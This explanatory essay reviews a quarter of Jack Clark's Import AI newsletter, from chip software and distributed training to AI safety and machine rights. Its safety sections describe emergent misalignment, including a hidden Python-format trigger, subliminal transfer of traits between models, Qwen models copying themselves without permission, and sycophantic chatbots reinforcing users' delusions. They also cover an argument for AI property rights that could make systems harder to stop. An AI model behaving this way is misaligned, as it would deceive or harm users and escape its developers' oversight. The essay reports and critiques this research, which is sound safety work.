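The comparison with GPT-3 doesn't fit the forecast. Language models reached a mass audience with ChatGPT in November 2022, about two and a half years after GPT-3 came out. At the same pace, world models would go mainstream around early 2028. Clark also didn't define "mainstream", and the public couldn't use Genie 3 when he wrote. His forecast about his own gaming habits is much clearer, and it isn't due for another year.

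Clark had some grounds for expecting rapid progress. By issue 426, Dynamics Lab had released Mirage 2, which anyone could play in a browser, and he considered it much better than the version from a few weeks before. In issue 425, he reported that Snap had made a video generator run on an iPhone at ten frames a second by shrinking a two-billion-parameter model to less than half its size. He suggested that phones would soon generate videos and, a little later, perhaps entire worlds. Going from videos to worlds is a big step, since a world model has to respond to its user immediately and keep track of what was behind them.

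### Writing software for chips

Several items on computing power described getting more out of chips through better software. One concerned kernels, the small programs that carry out operations on a chip, such as multiplying two large tables of numbers. A model performs these operations constantly, so a faster kernel saves time and money in training and use. If AI can write good kernels, it can help speed up AI research.

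In issue 423, Clark covered MultiKernelBench, a set of 285 kernel-writing tasks from two Chinese universities. Claude Sonnet 4's code for Nvidia chips compiled, meaning it could be turned into a program the chip can run, 92.3% of the time. Its code for Huawei's chips compiled 5.3% of the time, and the best model on those chips, DeepSeek-V3, reached only 10.2%. Compiling is the easiest of the benchmark's three tests, because a kernel that compiles can still give wrong results or run slowly.

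Clark suspected that such scores partly measure how much a model has read about Nvidia's software, rather than how well it understands kernels. Another result from the same paper supports this. GPT-4o's compilation rate for Huawei chips was almost five times as high when the researchers added an example of a similar kernel to the prompt. If lack of examples is the main problem, Huawei could reduce it by publishing more code. For now, Chinese companies that switch from Nvidia to Huawei get less help from AI in writing software.

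### Running and training models on many chips

ByteDance's HeteroScale software, which uses separate groups of chips to process prompts and generate answers, addresses another kind of waste. Demand for the two tasks changes during the day, and if one group is too small, the other sits idle. HeteroScale adjusts the size of both groups together and takes account of how well the chips are connected, because the first group has to send its results to the second.

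According to figures Clark quoted in issue 427, this raised average use of the chips by 26.6 percentage points and saved hundreds of thousands of chip-hours a day. Even 200,000 hours a day would equal more than 8,000 chips running around the clock. Clark compared language models to databases, which internet companies spent years making more efficient once their services grew very large. Savings on this scale are especially valuable to a Chinese company that can't freely buy the best American chips.

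In issue 428, Clark reported on a study that found smaller gains from newer optimisers than their developers had claimed. Optimisers are the rules that determine how training adjusts a model's parameters. Marin, a research organisation backed by Stanford University, compared ten of them on models of up to 1.2 billion parameters. Developers of newer optimisers had claimed to halve the number of training steps compared with AdamW, the usual choice, but the best was only about 1.4 times as fast. Clark praised the work and wanted Marin to repeat it with models of around 30 billion parameters, a common size for open-weight models in use.

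The same issue had an item on distributed training, a subject Clark had followed for some time. In *Import AI 380*, Clark (2024) described a 1.3-billion-parameter language model that University of Cambridge researchers and the company Flower Labs had trained this way, and imagined people pooling their hardware as they once shared files.

The main difficulty is communication, because in ordinary training the chips exchange results after every step, which requires extremely fast connections. EXO Labs' *Accelerating distributed AI research with EXO Gym* describes a method called DiLoCo, in which each chip trains independently and exchanges results only every 500 steps or so. This cuts the data the chips need to send by a factor of 100 to 1,000. EXO Gym, the startup's software, simulates such a network on a single laptop, and its developer hoped it would reduce the time needed to try a new method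 from a week to half a day.

Clark expected such methods to spread, but they reduce only the communication, not the huge number of chips that a frontier model needs. In issue 429, he estimated that a country would need millions of chips for a single training run to compete in building artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most mental work). The Swiss researchers behind Apertus had 4,096. Small groups could pool their chips, but for now distributed training probably gives the most help to large companies that already own many chips in several data centres.

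## What did it say about AI safety and the moral status of AI systems?

Fine-tuning can ruin a model, and two of the quarter's main safety items are about models that picked up bad behaviour from training data in unexpected ways. Others are about dangerous knowledge, persuasion and people who grow too attached to chatbots. Clark also wrote about what people might owe to AI systems, in both his commentary and his fiction.

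### Emergent misalignment

Earlier in 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues had trained GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it also became malicious in conversations that had nothing to do with code. They called this emergent misalignment. (Misalignment is behaviour that goes against what an AI system's developers or users intend.)

In issue 421, Clark covered OpenAI's attempt to explain emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, such as health, law and car maintenance, with good and bad answers to each. They fine-tuned each copy of GPT-4o on one set of answers, then tested it with 44 unrelated prompts. The copies trained on good answers behaved normally, but bad answers in any one field made a copy broadly misaligned. After training on bad car advice, for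 example, the model suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones.

To find the cause, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into features, many of which match a recognisable concept. Out of 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had grown most after the bad training and strengthened each one to test its effect. The feature with the strongest effect normally responds to the speech of morally dubious characters, so they named it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed the misalignment in the damaged copies.

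They argue that a model learns to imitate many kinds of characters from its original training text. Bad advice is more likely to come from a malicious or sarcastic character, so training on bad advice makes the model more likely to behave like such characters in other ways too. Clark saw this as support for a writer called Janus, who in 2022 had described language models as "simulators". He also reported that the damage is easy to repair. In one test, 35 short training steps on secure code reduced the misaligned answers to 0.1%. Clark left out Wang and colleagues' warning that this might not work for other kinds of misalignment.

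Later researchers mostly confirmed the part about characters. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open-weight models that could be used to turn misalignment on and off. However, training on human-written web documents about villains didn't reliably make models misaligned, while training on artificial questions and answers based on the same documents did, so the form of the data matters as well as its subject.

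The effect is also less common than the first experiments suggested. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only two of 12 open-weight models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. It usually appeared after the model had nearly mastered its task. In five of the seven training runs where it appeared, stopping earlier would have avoided it and kept at least 90% of the new skill.

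The claim that misalignment is easy to repair has held up worst. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 harmless conversations. The model passed the usual tests, but when told to format its answers as Python code, it gave misaligned answers about ten times as often, although still only 0.41% of the time. When they instead mixed good and bad data from the start, with 20% insecure code, misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% on ordinary prompts but reached 22.3% with the Python format. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) adds that near-instant repair can be an illusion caused by differences in the length of the training answers. After evening out the lengths, the researchers could repeatedly make models misaligned and then aligned again.

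These results also weaken the case for stopping early, because a developer has to test for misalignment to know when to stop, and the standard tests can miss it.

### Subliminal learning

In issue 425, Clark reported on a stranger way for bad behaviour to spread. A team that included Anthropic researchers had shown that one model can pass a trait to another through data that has no visible connection with it. The experiment has four steps:

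1. The researchers give a model a trait, such as a favourite animal, by fine-tuning it or simply instructing it. This model is the teacher.
2. They ask the teacher to do something unrelated, such as continue a series of numbers.
3. They discard any answer that has the wrong format, and sometimes use another model to look for hints of the trait.
4. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining answers.

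When the researchers asked the student about its favourite animal, it tended to name the teacher's. A teacher that became misaligned through training on insecure code produced misaligned students, even after the researchers removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666.

The trait passed only between models with the same base model. A teacher based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano could influence a student based on GPT-4.1 nano, but not one based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. The researchers attribute this to the matching teacher and student starting with nearly the same parameters. Training the student to copy any of the teacher's output pulls its parameters towards the teacher's, which also changes its answers on other subjects.

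Clark compared this to a double agent who turns a colleague by communicating in ways their employer can't see. The danger is greatest for a company that uses one of its models to write training data for the next.

The double agent now seems less reliable. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, studied the effect in small open-weight models. LoRA is a cheap method of fine-tuning that leaves a model's original table of weights, W₀, unchanged and adds the product of two much smaller tables, B and A:

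W = W₀ + (α / r) × B × A

Here α controls the strength of the change, and the rank r limits how complex it can be. Traits transferred best at intermediate ranks, and not at all when the researchers trained all the weights. One student, trained at rank 32 on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the test used the same opening instruction as the training. Without that instruction, the figure was 12.9%, not far above the 8.9% for a model without this training.

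The original experiments worked most reliably on OpenAI's models, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so this doesn't settle how serious the risk is for large models. Nief and colleagues also looked at harmless preferences rather than misalignment. A trait that shows up only with the right prompt is easy to miss in testing, even if it is fragile.

### What models know, and how to remove it

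In issue 422, Clark covered a Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory study that tested about 20 Chinese and Western models for a wide range of dangerous abilities. Every frontier model in the study did better than human experts on questions about hazardous biology, and most models complied with plainly harmful requests about chemistry. No model completed a cyberattack from start to finish on its own, and most did not secretly pursue their own goals. Some of Alibaba's Qwen models were the most likely to copy themselves onto other machines without permission.

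Clark was more struck by the list of risks than by the scores, because the list matched those in Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google's safety reports almost one for one. He found it reassuring that researchers in two rival countries worried about the same things. He also noticed that the study didn't test for loyalty to Communist Party doctrine, although many Chinese companies do. He criticized how the researchers measured honesty under pressure and deliberate underperformance, both of which Western laboratories also study.

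The overlap is encouraging, but some of it comes from borrowing. The Shanghai researchers took one experiment from Anthropic and Redwood Research, an American safety organisation, and used an existing benchmark of knowledge relevant to weapons. The overlap is therefore weak evidence that Chinese and Western researchers developed the same worries independently. It may still help diplomats, because governments can compare results more easily if their scientists use the same tests.

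Three weeks later, Clark reported on a way to keep such knowledge out of open-weight models. Researchers from EleutherAI (a non-profit laboratory), the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford removed text about biological threats before training. A language model first listed terms that often appear in such text. A smaller model, trained on examples labelled by experts, then decided whether to discard each document that contained more than two of those terms. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training, and the resulting models, with about 6.9 billion parameters, did as well on other subjects as models trained on unfiltered text.

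Safety training usually teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests, and anyone with the weights can try to train the refusals away. The filtered models have much less dangerous knowledge to uncover. They withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. A well-funded attacker could still do more training than that, as Clark noted, and a user who already has the missing information can paste it into a prompt.

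Clark expected the technique to spread because it works, and this also scared him. Almost everyone would agree to remove text that is mainly useful for making bioweapons. Instructions for making explosives from household products would probably come next, and removing them might damage more of a model's ordinary knowledge. After that, the choice of what to remove could become political. The worry is justified, particularly because users can't easily tell what a developer has left out.

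### Do dangerous skills spread to cheap models?

Issue 422 covered a persuasion study in which researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and several universities had 76,977 people each talk to one of 19 language models, which tried to change their minds on one of 707 political issues. Larger models were more persuasive, but post-training (further training after a model's initial training) raised persuasiveness by up to 51%, and better prompting by up to 27%.

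In one simple method, the researchers trained a model on more than 50,000 conversations to judge how persuasive a reply was, then had it choose the best of several replies. The most persuasive replies were packed with factual claims, though the claims didn't have to be true.

Clark concluded that anyone could make a cheap model good at persuasion, perhaps with help from a frontier model. He thought the same was probably true of any other skill, including cyberattacks and knowledge of biological weapons.

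The first conclusion has good support. The Shanghai researchers also found that small models could compete with large ones at persuasion, but models with fewer than about 32 billion parameters tended to be less persuasive than a single fixed message.

The inference from persuasion to every other skill is much weaker. Persuasion is unusually easy to improve, since any large language model has been trained on countless arguments and ordinary people can judge the results. The filtering experiment suggests that if a model's training data excluded dangerous biology, adding that knowledge later takes a lot of work. In cybersecurity, the Shanghai team found that a model needs a minimum level of general ability before it can handle complex tasks. The ransomware that ESET discovered shows that malware can use a free model, but not that the model makes the malware more dangerous.

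So Clark was probably right about skills that a model already partly has, but too sweeping about skills that depend on rare knowledge. This difference may not matter for policy for long, because open-weight models such as Kimi K2 were only months behind the frontier. Many dangerous skills will reach free models anyway unless developers filter their data.

### Chatbots and vulnerable people

In issue 424, Clark covered a paper by British researchers and clinicians on what they called "technological folie à deux", after the psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share. A lonely or delusional user tells a chatbot about a false belief. The chatbot, trained to be agreeable, supports it, and the user returns with a stronger version. The group wanted doctors to ask patients about their use of chatbots, companies to test their models on simulated patients, and regulators to expect the same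 standard of care from chatbots as from human clinicians.

Clark compared chatbots to funhouse mirrors that reflect whatever people put into them. He agreed the problem needed study, but also saw that protecting vulnerable users could look like censorship to everyone else. The paper describes how the harm might happen but doesn't measure how often it does.

INTIMA, a benchmark from the AI company Hugging Face, tests one part of this. Its makers studied Reddit posts about chatbots, identified 32 kinds of behaviour linked to companionship, and had language models write 368 prompts, such as one in which a user gives the chatbot a name. Another language model judged whether each reply encouraged the attachment or set limits. The four models tested all behaved differently, and none clearly did best. Clark wrote in issue 427 that it wasn't a great benchmark but was a start on something important.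 INTIMA mostly misses the danger described in the folie à deux paper, because a single reply can't show what happens over weeks of conversation.

The same issue has an item on seven vending machines that the startup Andon Labs put under the control of language models. The models' main fault was that they, too, were overly agreeable. One offered customers $50 of future credit for $1.

### Legal rights for AI systems

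In issue 421, Clark covered *AI Rights for Human Flourishing*, in which law researchers in Hong Kong and Houston argued that future AI systems should have some of the rights that companies have. The paper considers systems that act with considerable independence and compete with people at a wide range of work. It says they should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, but should not have a right to bear arms. It would also limit their privacy, their participation in politics and their freedom to copy themselves.

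The argument is mainly practical. A system that owns nothing has no reason to work hard or obey the law, because it has nothing to gain or lose. It also can't make a binding promise, so people can't safely cooperate with it. Under the proposal, companies could take a share of what the systems earn, so they would still have a reason to build them.

The authors also thought human wages could stay high. If an AI system could earn $1,000 an hour designing drugs, using it for a $30 job would waste $970, so a person would get that job even if the system could do it better. This holds only while there is more high-value work than AI systems can handle. But the authors also expected rapid growth because AI systems are easy to copy, and copying them would reduce the shortage that protects wages. Their argument therefore depends on something else staying scarce, such as the chips and electricity needed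 to run the copies.

Clark called the ideas provocative but necessary. He thought the alternative was "technofeudalism", in which a few people with supercomputers take over the world economy. He accepted the authors' claim that rights would make AI safer.

There is a serious objection to letting AI systems own property. Property restrains people partly because they want to keep it, and nobody knows whether an AI system would care about that. The experiments on emergent misalignment show that training on a few thousand examples can drastically change a model's behaviour. A system with harmful goals could use its money to hire people and buy computing power, which would make it harder to stop. Clark's item came directly after the one on MIRI's tools for halting AI, but he didn't discuss how a government would switch off a system that could sue it.

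### The Sentience Accords stories

Clark's fiction went further than the law paper. From issue 422 to issue 425, every Tech Tales story took place in a future shaped by the Sentience Accords, an imaginary settlement that gives machines rights:

- In issue 422, a lawyer for the machines questions the head of an AI company. He once wrote an essay about machine rights, then released a model that his own staff considered a "moral patient", meaning a being whose interests matter for their own sake. Clark has him remember very little.
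- In issue 423, search parties open secret government sites to rescue forgotten machine minds. Some are friendly and many have gone mad, while others are so dangerous that satellites stand ready to destroy the area. Clark called it archaeology for machines.
- In issue 424, a machine testifies that engineers left it stuck for two weeks in a faulty training environment, which felt like years. Among his inspirations, Clark listed real bugs at AI companies.
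- In issue 425, AI companies secretly pay for extreme machine-rights groups in order to make the whole cause look ridiculous. Clark wrote that the failings of the AI safety movement were one of his inspirations.

Clark had already listed the accords as an inspiration for a story from around issue 387, in which safety authorities monitor the "System Welfare" of powerful models. Machine suffering is a fictional premise in the stories, so they aren't evidence that he thought the models of 2025 suffered.

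### Clark's stated views and the later dispute

In his own voice, Clark was more cautious but leaned the same way. In issue 426, he described a study in which people and eight language models completed patterns of shapes or words. The largest models did about as well as people, and their internal activity slightly resembled human brain activity, though the resemblance wasn't statistically significant. In response, Clark proposed that things that behave alike should be treated similarly, and he expected this to apply to people and language models. In issue 427, he added, without giving evidence, that he increasingly saw self-awareness as a natural result of growing intelligence.

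The study offers little support for that conclusion. Similar internal patterns show that two systems organise information in similar ways, but not that both have experiences. Behaviour is also poor evidence of experience in systems trained to imitate human writing. Clark's item on emergent misalignment strengthens this objection, because a model that can imitate a villain can presumably also imitate a suffering machine.

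Anthropic has since taken some steps in case its models matter morally, though none comes close to giving them legal rights. Business Standard reported in October 2026 that the company would ban "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models from 12 November. The ban covers only extreme cases, and Anthropic says it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status.

Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, argues that AI systems are not conscious and don't suffer. TechSpot later reported that he had called protecting their welfare "very dangerous", because models that learn in training that their welfare matters will be very hard to control. The law researchers expected rights to make AI systems easier to live with. The two claims are hard to test separately, since if a model had legal rights, its training data would almost certainly mention them.
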